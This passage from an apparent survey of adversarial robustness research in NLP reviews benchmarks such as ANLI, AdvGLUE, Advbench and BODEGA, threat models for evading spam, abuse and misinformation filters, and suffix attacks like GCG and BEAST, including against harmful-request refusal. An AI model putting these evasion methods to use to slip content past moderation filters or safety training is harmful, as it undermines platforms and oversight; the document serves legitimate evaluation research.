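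The models might have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences that first appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. When nouns were removed, all eight language models tested kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including words such as "not", all seven models tested this way kept more of their performance on the items without the cues. Memorisation can't explain that pattern, but the two kinds of item also differed in length, and most items had a label from only one volunteer.

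The same models got 93% to 98% of the cue-free items right with nothing deleted. They can evidently draw the inferences, but a high MNLI score doesn't show whether they did.

### Data from new sources, challenge sets and contrast sets

Gupta and colleagues also asked which established robustness tests are still hard for a well-trained model. They collected the pairs of training and test data in 177 conference papers from 2020 to 2022, kept 101 pairs, and fine-tuned 19 models. In 14 pairs where the test data came from a new source, at least one model scored above 90% on its original test set and lost no more than 3 points on the new data. For example, models trained on MNLI did well on SNLI but not on DNLI, another inference dataset. Some of the other 87 pairs are not good tests either, because models did equally badly on familiar and new data.

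A *challenge set* consists of items chosen or written to expose a particular weakness. For each set, Gupta and colleagues reported the best score among models with at least 85% accuracy on their original test set.

| Challenge set | What makes it difficult | Best accuracy | Drop from original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-IMDB (sentiment) | People edited reviews to reverse their sentiment | 94.5% | 2.1 points |
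| MNLI-hard, matched | A hypothesis-only classifier fails | 88.4% | 3.0 points |
| SNLI-hard | A hypothesis-only classifier fails | 85.5% | 6.6 points |
| HANS, subsequence part | Hypothesis repeats a run of words from the premise | 70.3% | 21.9 points |
| ANLI, round 1 | People wrote items to fool a model | 66.0% | 26.1 points |
| ANLI, round 2 | The same, against a stronger model | 53.5% | 38.6 points |
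| ANLI, round 3 | The same, with more varied texts | 49.6% | 42.5 points |

Sentiment models still performed well, and larger models had closed most of the gap that Gururangan and colleagues found on the hard subsets. HANS and ANLI still caused large drops. A HANS-style item might pair "The guard near the singers shouted" with "The singers shouted", which doesn't follow from the first sentence.

*Contrast sets* test for the opposite error from adversarial examples. An expert makes small edits that change an item's correct answer, and the model has to change its answer to match. The score, called *consistency*, is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right. Gupta and colleagues prompted Flan-T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, on ten such datasets. Its consistency was well below its accuracy on the original items and was low on every dataset except IMDB. Having the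 model write out its reasoning first did not clearly help on most datasets.

Some of that gap is simple arithmetic, since a model that gets each item right 90% of the time, independently, will get all four items in a set right only 66% of the time. A fair comparison would compare measured consistency with that expected figure. Even so, contrast sets are a useful check on defences, because a model trained to ignore word changes may also ignore those that change the correct answer.

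### ANLI and Dynabench

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI to replace tests that quickly became too easy for models. A crowd worker saw a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but a current model would get wrong. After each attempt, the worker saw the model's confidence in each label and could try again, up to a limit. Two other people then labelled each hypothesis the model got wrong, and a third broke ties. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and started again.

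One passage described a Mexican journalist's work before his assassination. A worker wrote "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia", which follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

| Round | Model under attack | Attempts allowed | Verified model errors | Average time per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 5 | 18.3% of hypotheses | 199 seconds |
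| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 10 | 8.1% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | Retrained RoBERTa models | 10 | 8.6% | 284 seconds |

ANLI's test sets contain 3,200 examples, all verified model errors, so they are hard by construction for the models that the workers attacked. BERT scored 0% on round 1, where random guessing would score 33%.

The model that workers write against also affects comparisons between models. When trained on SNLI and MNLI alone, RoBERTa beat BERT on MNLI by about 4 points. But on round 3 of ANLI, which workers had written against RoBERTa models, RoBERTa scored 22.1% and BERT scored 28.8%. ANLI can thus rank a weaker model above a stronger one because workers wrote the examples to fool the stronger one.

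ANLI isn't free of shortcuts either. A RoBERTa model trained on all the available inference data, including ANLI, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds, while a version given only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. Adding the premise made almost no difference in rounds 2 and 3, where the gaps of 2.6 and 1.6 points could be due to chance on test sets of 1,000 to 1,200 items. Nie, Williams and colleagues concluded that the items were too difficult for the models of 2019, since the same training data worked well on MNLI. But the hypothesis-only scores are also well above chance, so the workers had left new cues in the hypotheses they wrote.

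*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public web platform, starting with inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. People tried to fool a live model, and others checked the results. For sentiment, verified model errors made up 35% of the examples. This contrasts sharply with the 94.5% on C-IMDB, though *Dynabench* also added a neutral label, which makes the task harder. Sentiment models can pass the published challenge sets and still fail when someone looks for new mistakes.

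The sentiment team also found that workers who wrote examples by editing a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than those who wrote from scratch.

### AdvGLUE and the examples it rejected

People wrote ANLI by hand, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a fixed test set, AdvGLUE, mostly from the output of attack programs. They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from the GLUE benchmark, including SST-2 and MNLI. The methods included word substitution, misspelling, paraphrase, distracting additions such as random web links, and existing human-written tests.

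For most of the automatic attacks, an altered text had to pass three checks:

1. It had to fool all three models used in the construction, one based on BERT and two on RoBERTa.
2. A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, the researchers kept the texts most similar to the originals.
3. At least four of five trained crowd workers had to agree on a label, and it had to be the original one.

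About 90% of the generated adversarial examples failed, with average rejection rates ranging from 86% on SST-2 to 96% on a task about duplicate questions. In their summary, Wang and colleagues attribute the 90% to altered meanings and misled annotators, but their own breakdown doesn't support this. Automatic checks removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, and some of those may have been valid, such as examples that fooled BERT but not RoBERTa. Human annotators rejected about half of the rest or somewhat more, more often because they disagreed with each other than because the label had changed.

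The filtering also changed which attack looked best. The table gives the average success rate against the three models, before and after all the checks.

| Attack | SST-2: before | SST-2: after | MNLI: before | MNLI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.4% | 9.0% | 61.5% | 1.6% |
| TextBugger | 88.1% | 8.9% | 69.4% | 8.9% |
| SememePSO | 89.1% | 8.3% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 39.8% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 2.6% |

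On MNLI, SememePSO led TextBugger by 9 points before the checks and trailed it by 5 afterwards. TextBugger's edits here are misspellings, which people can still understand, while SememePSO replaces words, which often changes the correct answer when the hypothesis is short. TextFooler kept far more of its successes on SST-2 than on MNLI, as one would expect given that reviews are more redundant than inference pairs.

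The finished AdvGLUE test set has 4,978 items. About a third came from the human-written tests and the distracting additions, which Wang and colleagues did not filter because they considered them valid by design or already checked. In 2021 the best model on AdvGLUE, DeBERTa, averaged 60.9% there and 92.7% on the original GLUE tasks. ELECTRA averaged 41.7% on AdvGLUE and 93.2% on GLUE, so the two models were 19.2 points apart on the harder set but only 0.5 points apart on the original tasks.

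### Do these sets still separate models?

ANLI helps, at least among the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in November 2026. The ANLI column shows the average over the three rounds.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 56.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% |
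| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% |

The two OLMo models had the same training data but differ in size. Their scores are half a point apart on MNLI and 10 points apart on ANLI, and the ANLI gap is far larger than chance would produce on 3,200 items. Qwen3.8-27B matches both models on MNLI and scores almost 14 points higher than the larger OLMo model on ANLI.

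The scores are less reliable for ranking the models by ability. Each model received one wording of the instructions per task, and all but Grok 4.7 answered without reasoning first. Grok's figures come from only 400 items per task. Muse Glimmer and DeepSeek also tended to favour one answer when items were altered, and Muse Glimmer's low MNLI score reflects the same bias. The study left out the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so models may already be closer to the highest achievable score on ANLI than the table suggests. That score is a little below 100%, because an expert who reviewed 1,500 of ANLI's development items found 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

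A task can separate models and still be poor for comparing attacks. A model that scores 56% on a three-label task may have guessed many of its correct answers. If it either knows the answer or guesses at random, it knows about 34% of the answers and guesses another 22% correctly, so nearly two in five of its correct answers are luck. At 89%, only about one in sixteen is. An attack can probably flip a guess with almost any edit, and each flip counts as a success. To compare attacks on a hard task, researchers need a victim model that does well on it.

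Recent AdvGLUE scores are harder to find, although researchers still use the set. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a suite run on over 50 language models, and reports that GPT-4o is susceptible to adversarial attacks, particularly to altered MNLI items. The suite has only 576 AdvGLUE items across all tasks, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, and close scores can't establish a ranking. The paper also calls the items jailbreak prompts, although items such as misspelt film reviews don't request anything forbidden.

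AdvGLUE++, a larger successor to AdvGLUE, adds examples aimed at newer models, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, measures robustness as the fall in accuracy from the original GLUE items to their AdvGLUE++ versions. The models under attack have changed since 2021, but the tasks are still SST-2, MNLI and duplicate-question detection, and some of the edits still come from TextFooler.

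### What a fixed set of attacks can't measure

A *static test set* is a fixed collection of items that every model faces. Testing a model on one involves no new attack, so a high score shows only that old examples don't work on it. Let $A(x_i)$ be all the valid altered versions of input $x_i$ that an attacker could use, and let $x_i^{\text{old}}$ be the one in the test set. Then for any model $F$,

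$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbb{1}[F(x') = y_i] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[F(x_i^{\text{old}}) = y_i].$$

The left side is the model's accuracy when an attacker finds the best edit for each input. The static score on the right is always at least that high.

A model can score much higher on a static test than against an attack adapted to it. Raina and colleagues' overconfident model did much worse against an adapted attack than against examples made for an ordinary model, which are what a static test would have used.

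ANLI's rounds give another example. Adding round 1 data to RoBERTa's training raised its score on the round 1 test from 54.0% to 68.7%. Workers then attacked models trained this way, and the retrained RoBERTa scored 19.3% on the resulting round 2 test. That score exaggerates the weakness, because the test contains only successful attacks. The workers' success rate is a better guide. It was 8.1%, lower than in round 1, so the new model was harder to fool but still far from safe.

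A static test set is also a poor basis for ranking attacks. AdvGLUE's results include separate scores for items from different kinds of attack, but the lowest score doesn't reliably identify the strongest attack, because the order depends on the model being tested. Among the word-level attacks, misspellings were the hardest for BERT, which got 32.0% of those items right, and the easiest for DeBERTa, which got 74.9% right. The filters used to build the set also favoured examples that transfer between BERT and RoBERTa, so an attack that works extremely well on one model but transfers badly would contribute few items. To compare two attacks, a researcher has to run both on the same victim model under the same rules, as Wang and colleagues did while building the set.

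### The case for keeping static sets

A failure on a checked item is evidence of a weakness in the tested model, even if the item was written to fool a different model. Static sets also let researchers compare many models on identical inputs without running a resource-intensive search for each, and let others repeat the test exactly. Error rates from different Dynabench tasks aren't directly comparable because the models and interfaces differ.

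Human checking is expensive, but a static test set can be reused without paying for it again. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and validating an item at about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and $1.00 for ANLI. Live testing against people costs money every round, and each new error is likely to cost more to find as models improve.

Any public test can leak into training data, but the evidence so far is fairly reassuring for ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model. They found text from over 70% of the passages in ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia, but from only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. When words were removed, models lost about as much performance on items whose passages had been found as on the others. The search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed paraphrases.

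Kiela and colleagues advised against relying only on the newest adversarial round, because annotators may concentrate on one weakness while models lose the ability to handle older ones. They recommended testing on every round and on good static test sets.

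## What makes a test task realistic?

Hardly anyone has a reason to attack a sentiment or inference item, even a harder one. In the standard sentiment tests, the attacker changes a few words in a negative film review so that a model classifies it as positive, but someone who wanted to raise a film's score would simply write a positive review.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar complaint about research on image classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change its pixels by a small total amount, and wins if the classifier makes an error. Many of the papers presented such errors as a security danger, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service for which these rules described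 the threat. They called the research "toy games".

### Goal, knowledge and freedom of action

In their view, anyone who claims to improve security should start from a threat model that fits a real system and states the attacker's goal, knowledge and freedom of action. They distinguished five levels of this freedom.

| Freedom of action | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
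| Content-preserving change | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Innocent-sounding audio that gives a voice assistant a command |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a certain payload | Email spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

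Word substitution attacks on film reviews fit the second row, with extra limits on how much of the review may change. Spammers fit the fourth row because they can throw a message away and write another, so they don't need an altered text to resemble an original.

Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether a real attacker would choose the method under study. Papers on image defences often imagine an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. The attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

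An attacker may not need to alter any inputs, and can instead submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the *test set attack*. Every model with imperfect clean accuracy is vulnerable to it, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes it easier.

They then tried a defence for handwritten digits that had withstood every attack within the usual rules. When they changed only the background of each image, leaving the digit legible, the model got none of the images right. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six tries. The defence worked under the rules its designers had set, but an attacker who only needs to keep the digit readable can change the image in many other ways.

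### Filters as victims

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) applies this argument to text. It lists the test tasks in eleven papers on text attacks. All eleven used sentiment analysis and nine used natural language inference, but only three included fake news or hate speech, which someone might actually want to get past a classifier.

Their typical attacker wants to post abuse on a site that filters it. The message has to get past the filter, and readers have to understand the insult, but it doesn't matter if they notice the altered spelling. Substituting synonyms can easily make the message hard to understand, as when the word substitution attack PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer" in a crude joke.

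This attacker also has decision-only access, because the site shows only whether the post went up. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritized fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning, and using few queries and little computing. They gave lower priority to small edits and fluent text. Of the four constraints that Morris and colleagues described, only preserving meaning remained a top priority.

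To test attacks under these conditions, Chen and colleagues assembled Advbench, a collection of ten datasets for five security tasks. (A later collection of harmful requests, which researchers use to test jailbreaks on AI assistants, has the same name but is a different thing.)

| Task | Datasets | What the filter should catch | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | LUN, SATNews | Satire, hoaxes and propaganda among news articles | 499 and 647 |
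| Disinformation | Amazon-LB, CGFake | Unverified or computer-generated product reviews | 100 and 67 |
| Abuse | HSOL, Jigsaw2018 | Hateful or offensive tweets, toxic Wikipedia comments | 14 and 58 |
| Spam | Enron, SpamAssassin | Unwanted email | 312 and 309 |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE, FAS | Confidential content in company email | 22 and 29 |

Not all of these tasks have a plausible attacker. The satire in SATNews comes from 14 websites that declare themselves satirical, so its writers have no reason to disguise it.

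Several of the labels also describe a text's origin rather than its content. A computer-generated review is still computer-generated after any number of edits, and a reader can't tell from a review whether Amazon verified it. For these tasks, it makes little sense to ask whether people would still give the altered text its original label. Chen and colleagues instead ask whether the content the attacker wanted to spread has survived.

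### Ten security datasets, seven attack settings

Chen and colleagues attacked a BERT model on each dataset with five existing attacks, one of them at two strengths. They also used ROCKET, a simple attack of their own that edits characters and adds unrelated words. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on four of the datasets.

| Attack | SpamAssassin | LUN news | HSOL hate speech | CGFake reviews |
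|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.2% | 0.4% | 10.4% | 18.2% |
| PWWS | 0.3% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 69.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.2% | 7.0% | 56.8% | 94.6% |
| SememePSO | 0.9% | 0.9% | 66.9% | 67.2% |
| DeepWordBug, weaker | 0.1% | 0.1% | 56.4% | 41.7% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger | 0.0% | 0.2% | 85.4% | 68.8% |
| ROCKET | 1.1% | 7.2% | 72.4% | 97.2% |
| *Clean accuracy* | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.7% | 99.1% |

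Spam filtering is among the most realistic text security tasks, but here it is nearly useless for comparing attacks because the results in all seven settings are close to zero. Even with 1,000 emails per attack, the difference between 1.1% and 2.2% would fall just short of statistical significance.

Clean accuracy doesn't show how easily a model can be attacked on a task. The model was almost equally accurate on SpamAssassin and CGFake, but ROCKET attacks succeeded on about 1% of the emails and 97% of the reviews. Chen and colleagues suggest the victim model's high accuracy as one reason attacks fail on spam and news, but the CGFake result makes that hard to accept as the main reason.

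Text length fits the results better. On the four datasets whose texts average over 300 words, 27 of the 28 success rates are at most 7.2%, and the exception is BERT-Attack's 30.6% on SATNews. On the six datasets with shorter texts, every success rate is at least 9.0%. But length can't be the whole explanation either, since TextFooler succeeded on 85% of full-length IMDB reviews when it had access to the model's confidence scores.

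Decision-only access probably makes length matter more. Suppose a filter misclassifies a 300-word email only after three particular replacements, and each word has five candidates. If each correct replacement visibly lowers the filter's score, an attacker who sees scores can find them one at a time, with at most $3 \times 300 \times 5 = 4{,}500$ queries. An attacker who sees only decisions learns nothing from the first or second correct replacement, and may have to try every combination:

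$$\binom{300}{3} \times 5^3 \approx 557 \text{ million}.$$

For a 14-word tweet that needs only one replacement, both attackers need at most 70 queries. Real texts usually have more than one combination that works, so the true gap is smaller, but it still tends to grow with text length.

The results in the table are weaker evidence about the older attacks than they appear, because Chen and colleagues ran TextFooler without the confidence scores its search relies on. They also list an attack by Maheshwary and colleagues (2021) that was designed for decision-only access, but they didn't test it.

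The low rates on SpamAssassin don't show that the filter is safe from spammers, either. BERT-Attack made an average of 4,336 queries per email and succeeded on 2.2% of emails. If the average includes failed attempts, the attack needed about 197,000 queries per success. A spammer who sent different, unaltered messages would get one through in about 143 attempts, assuming that the filter misses spam at its overall error rate of 0.7%. Sending different messages wouldn't help a spammer who needs one particular message to arrive, so researchers have to specify which kind of spammer a test represents.

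### The order of attacks changes with the task

Of the seven attacks, PWWS ranked last on HSOL and third on CGFake, while DeepWordBug ranked first on HSOL and fourth on CGFake. The rank correlation between the two datasets is 0.36. Between HSOL and Jigsaw2018, the other abuse dataset, it is 0.93, which suggests that the rankings on HSOL and CGFake differ because of the task and not just because of noise. Rankings can still be similar across tasks, as with CGFake and EDENCE, where the correlation is 0.82.

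The ranking of the attacks changes again when we check whether the altered texts keep their harmful meaning. For abuse and for disinformation, Chen and colleagues took 100 altered texts per attack and had three people score each from 0 (the harmful meaning is gone) to 2 (it is fully intact). On abuse, ROCKET averaged 1.98, DeepWordBug 1.03 and BERT-Attack 0.35. If we treat half the average score as the rough share of messages that survived, DeepWordBug's success rate on HSOL falls from 85% to 44%, while ROCKET's 72% hardly changes. This adjustment is crude, because a score of 1 means that the text was ambiguous and the ratings combine both abuse datasets, but the gap of nearly a full point between ROCKET and DeepWordBug is large.

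The choice of attack matters just as much for judging a defence. Chen and colleagues tested a defence that replaces unusually rare words with more common ones. On HSOL, it repaired 85% of TextFooler's successful texts, 13% of ROCKET's and 1% of the stronger DeepWordBug's. This is not surprising, since the defence was meant for word substitution, and a spelling corrector might have done much better. Still, a site that chose its abuse filter by results against TextFooler would have learned very little about the attacks it is likely to face.

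### Does the text have to look natural?

Chen and colleagues rank fluency second, though they acknowledge that spam and fake news work better if they read naturally. The ranking seems right for abuse, because a misspelt insult is still insulting.

It fits fake reviews and false news much less well, because these have to persuade someone after they get past the filter. A shopper will probably ignore a review that seems to have been garbled by a program. Phishing emails have the same problem, since security training teaches people to look for errors and awkward wording. These attackers need text that reads naturally, so ROCKET's 97.2% on CGFake probably overstates how many useful fake reviews it would produce.

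In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) had Mechanical Turk workers rate how suspicious they found sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it, with no alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Unaltered sentences averaged 2.05. Sentences altered by the genetic attack averaged 2.23 and those altered by TextFooler 2.24, neither significantly different from the originals. Sentences altered by a misspelling attack averaged 2.55 and those altered by BAE 2.68, both significantly different from the originals.

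Misspelling therefore looks good on Chen and colleagues' first priorities and worse on naturalness. This is a real conflict between goals, and the right balance depends on what the attacker is trying to do. (Tonni and colleagues let the misspelling attack alter up to half the words, so a lighter version might arouse less suspicion.)

Automatic similarity scores don't measure suspicion. Tonni and colleagues compared their suspicion ratings with eleven such scores, and the strongest correlation was −0.14. An attack can score as very similar to the original on every automatic measure and still look odd to a reader. This is a problem for any benchmark that treats similarity as a measure of overall quality.

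Human ratings are noisy too. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score to only 43. Tonni and colleagues still trained a model that predicted the ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.52. They added the model to TextFooler as an extra constraint and tested the constrained attack on 23 sentences for which the ordinary attack had produced suspicious text. In 18 of the 23 pairs, most raters thought the constrained version seemed more human. A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in a hundred.

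The study itself was not fully realistic, because it used film reviews and the raters knew that a program had altered some of them. Someone skimming reviews before buying a hairdryer is less alert than these raters, while someone who has just had phishing training may be more alert.

### Attacks on misinformation filters

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a benchmark around one kind of attacker, a person who wants unreliable content to pass as reliable. Their benchmark, BODEGA, has four tasks with about 400 texts each for the attacks. An attack's score on one text is

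$$\text{BODEGA score} = \mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq f(x^*)] \times \text{Sem}(x, x^*) \times \text{Char}(x, x^*),$$

where $x$ is the original, $x^*$ the altered text and $f$ the victim. Sem is a similarity of meaning computed by a language model, and Char is the share of characters left unchanged. Both run from 0 to 1. Przybyła and colleagues chose this over a fixed similarity threshold because nobody knows how many words one can swap in a news story before it loses its credibility.

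They ran eight attacks on a small LSTM-type network, BERT, and two sizes of Google's Gemma model. The table shows average scores for three of the attacks and, in brackets, the share of texts whose label changed.

| Task | What the filter should catch | BERT-Attack | Genetic attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | Articles from strongly partisan outlets | 0.56 (90%) | 0.38 (81%) | 0.25 (33%) |
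| Propaganda | Sentences that use a propaganda technique | 0.46 (72%) | 0.49 (84%) | 0.20 (26%) |
| Fact-checking | Claims that the supplied evidence refutes | 0.57 (83%) | 0.52 (77%) | 0.26 (31%) |
| Rumours | Twitter threads that begin with a rumour | 0.25 (62%) | 0.24 (53%) | 0.13 (19%) |

In BODEGA, BERT-Attack changed the label of 90% of the partisan articles, compared with 7% of LUN's articles and 31% of SATNews's in Advbench. One likely reason is that BODEGA gives the attacker more access. The attacker sees the filter's scores, knows what type of model it is, has its training data and may make unlimited queries. Another is that the filters were much less accurate on partisan news, with F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.78, which leaves more articles close to the boundary between labels. An experiment that changed only the access would show how much each reason contributes.

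Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that platforms reveal almost nothing about their filters, so this access is generous. They defend it partly by arguing that an attacker with similar training data could build a substitute filter and query it without limit. In the fact-checking task, the attacker may also edit the evidence. This is plausible because the evidence comes from Wikipedia, which the public can edit.

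The attacker's goal also affects which task looks hardest. Przybyła and colleagues first counted any change of label, including from wrong to right. They then counted only attacks that got unreliable content past a filter that had correctly caught it, which is what their attacker wants. For the larger Gemma model, the best attack on rumours scored 0.21 by the first count and 0.44 by the second. On partisan news, the best score fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The model's most robust task was therefore rumour detection by the first count and partisan news by the second.

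Larger models were not consistently more robust to attacks. On fact-checking, the best attack of this second kind scored 27% higher against the larger Gemma model than against BERT, although Gemma was more accurate on unaltered text.

A realistic topic doesn't ensure that an attack's edits preserve the correct answer. Fact-checking is natural language inference with a premise from an encyclopaedia, and small edits can reverse the answer just as easily. In one item, the evidence and the claim both say that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film. BERT-Attack changed the year in the claim to 1987. The filter correctly changed its answer, but the attack earned a high score because it had changed only one character.

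Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 examples with the highest automatic scores for each task from BERT-Attack's run against the small network. The attack had seriously changed the meaning of 8 of the 20 rumour threads and 5 of the fact-checking items, but only one partisan article and no propaganda sentences. Typical examples may well be worse, since these were the highest-scoring ones.

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 public competition based on BODEGA. Entrants received the victim models and sample texts, and had to produce adversarial examples. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), which describes an entry that combined several existing attacks, reports that the competition covered five subject areas and three victim models (BERT, RoBERTa and an LSTM-type network).

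The organisers also had people check altered texts. In the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, judges decided by majority vote that 318 of 680 texts had kept their meaning, 246 had changed it and 116 made no sense. The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, more than half of the texts would have failed to convey the original message. The automatic score remains in use, for instance in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024).

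### What unrealistic attacks are good for

The standard attacks still have uses besides security. Chen and colleagues list three: testing how a model handles unfamiliar input, explaining its decisions, and providing extra training data. A model that classifies a review differently because "film" has become "films" has a defect whether or not anyone would exploit it, and ordinary users make small changes like that all the time.

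These uses need different rules. Someone looking for defects should make sure the altered text keeps its correct answer, and small edits help with that. Gilmer and colleagues consider this a good reason to study small changes to images, since a slightly altered image can keep its old label without anyone checking it. But the developer has the model, so the search can also use information that an outsider couldn't see.

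Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks which use confidence scores but not the model's parameters have limited value for either purpose, because real attackers have less access than this and developers have more. This conclusion is slightly too strong. An attack that needs only scores can run unchanged on very different models, which makes it useful for comparing them. It also gives a cautious estimate of the risk from an attacker who has built a good substitute for the filter.

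The case for hardening models is weaker. Gilmer's co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped introduce small-change tests for images, hoping that solutions to an easy problem would carry over to harder ones. By 2018, the best solutions involved training directly on the test's own measure, and they did not seem to carry over. Raina and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where training on misspellings helped much more against misspellings than against TextFooler. Showing that a form of training makes a model generally harder to fool therefore requires testing the model against attacks that were not used in the training.

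Hardening can also cost accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a defence loses $L$ points of clean accuracy and gains $G$ points under attack, and a share $q$ of inputs come from attackers. If all errors are equally bad, the defence is worth having only if

$$q > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

For one image defence that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the break-even share of attackers was 7.1%. A spam filter may well face a share that high, but a program that sorts film reviews almost certainly doesn't.

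## Do purpose-built harder tasks separate methods better?

Researchers can choose or build several tasks and adjust the attack to each, instead of borrowing one standard task. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* to find out whether larger models are harder to attack and whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computing power.

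Howe and colleagues mainly attacked ten models from the Pythia family, which has the advantage that every size was trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). As classifiers, these models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers also tested the newer Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples per task.

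| Task | Question | Clean accuracy, smallest and largest Pythia | Clean accuracy, smallest and largest Qwen2.5 | GCG iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Is this email spam? | 98.0%, 99.0% | 99.5%, 99.5% | 10 |
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | 86.1%, 95.5% | 95.0%, 96.5% | 10 |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful? | 60.9%, 60.9% | 67.0%, 71.0% | 2 |
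| Harmless | In which is it more harmless? | 59.4%, 68.8% | 66.8%, 71.0% | 2 |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | 99.5%, 99.5% | – | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6%, 96.0% | – | 2 |

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, consists of harmful requests that an assistant should refuse, with a language model judging the replies.

The two tasks at the bottom of the table solve the problem of validity. A program generates the items, and the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after the second password or word. The attacks only add text at the end, so they can't change the right answer, and nobody has to check it. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand. In those tasks, even text added at the end can make the right answer uncertain. In one of their Harmless examples, the attack's text includes "They say you're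 too moronic", and a reader who took this as part of the second conversation might well judge that conversation more harshly.

### Three ways to choose an ending

All three attacks leave the original text alone and append a short string, usually nonsense. They differ in how they choose it.

*RandomToken* adds ten random tokens, checks whether the model's answer is now wrong, and if not, tries ten new ones. It needs only the model's decision.

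*GCG* (greedy coordinate gradient) is a white-box attack. It starts with ten arbitrary tokens and uses the model's internal values to estimate which replacements would most increase the error. In each iteration, it tests 128 candidate strings that differ from the current one by a single token and keeps the best.

*BEAST* builds a 25-token ending one token at a time. At each step, it samples seven continuations of each of its seven partial endings and keeps the best seven of the resulting 49. It needs the model's scores but not its parameters.

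Howe and colleagues chose the number of GCG iterations for each task to avoid ceiling and floor effects, so the attack success rates can't be compared across tasks. A 50% success rate after two iterations on WordLength would indicate a much weaker model than 50% after ten on Spam.

Two iterations were enough for Helpful and Harmless, where the models were often wrong anyway, but also for WordLength, where the largest Pythia model scored 96%.

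### Which task separated the models?

On IMDB, GCG succeeded on nearly 100% of reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. On Spam, larger models were not reliably harder to attack, and a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were not visibly more robust. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the results on Helpful were unclear.

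IMDB, one of the oldest and easiest tasks, therefore best separated small models from large ones. Helpful was far harder, but the smallest and largest Pythia models had the same clean accuracy on it, although the largest was about 1,500 times the size of the smallest.

On StrongREJECT, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently harder to attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models, unlike the classifiers, had already received safety training, and larger models learn more from each training example. The task is less useful for comparing a wide range of sizes because the smallest model handled only 56% of the requests correctly before any attack.

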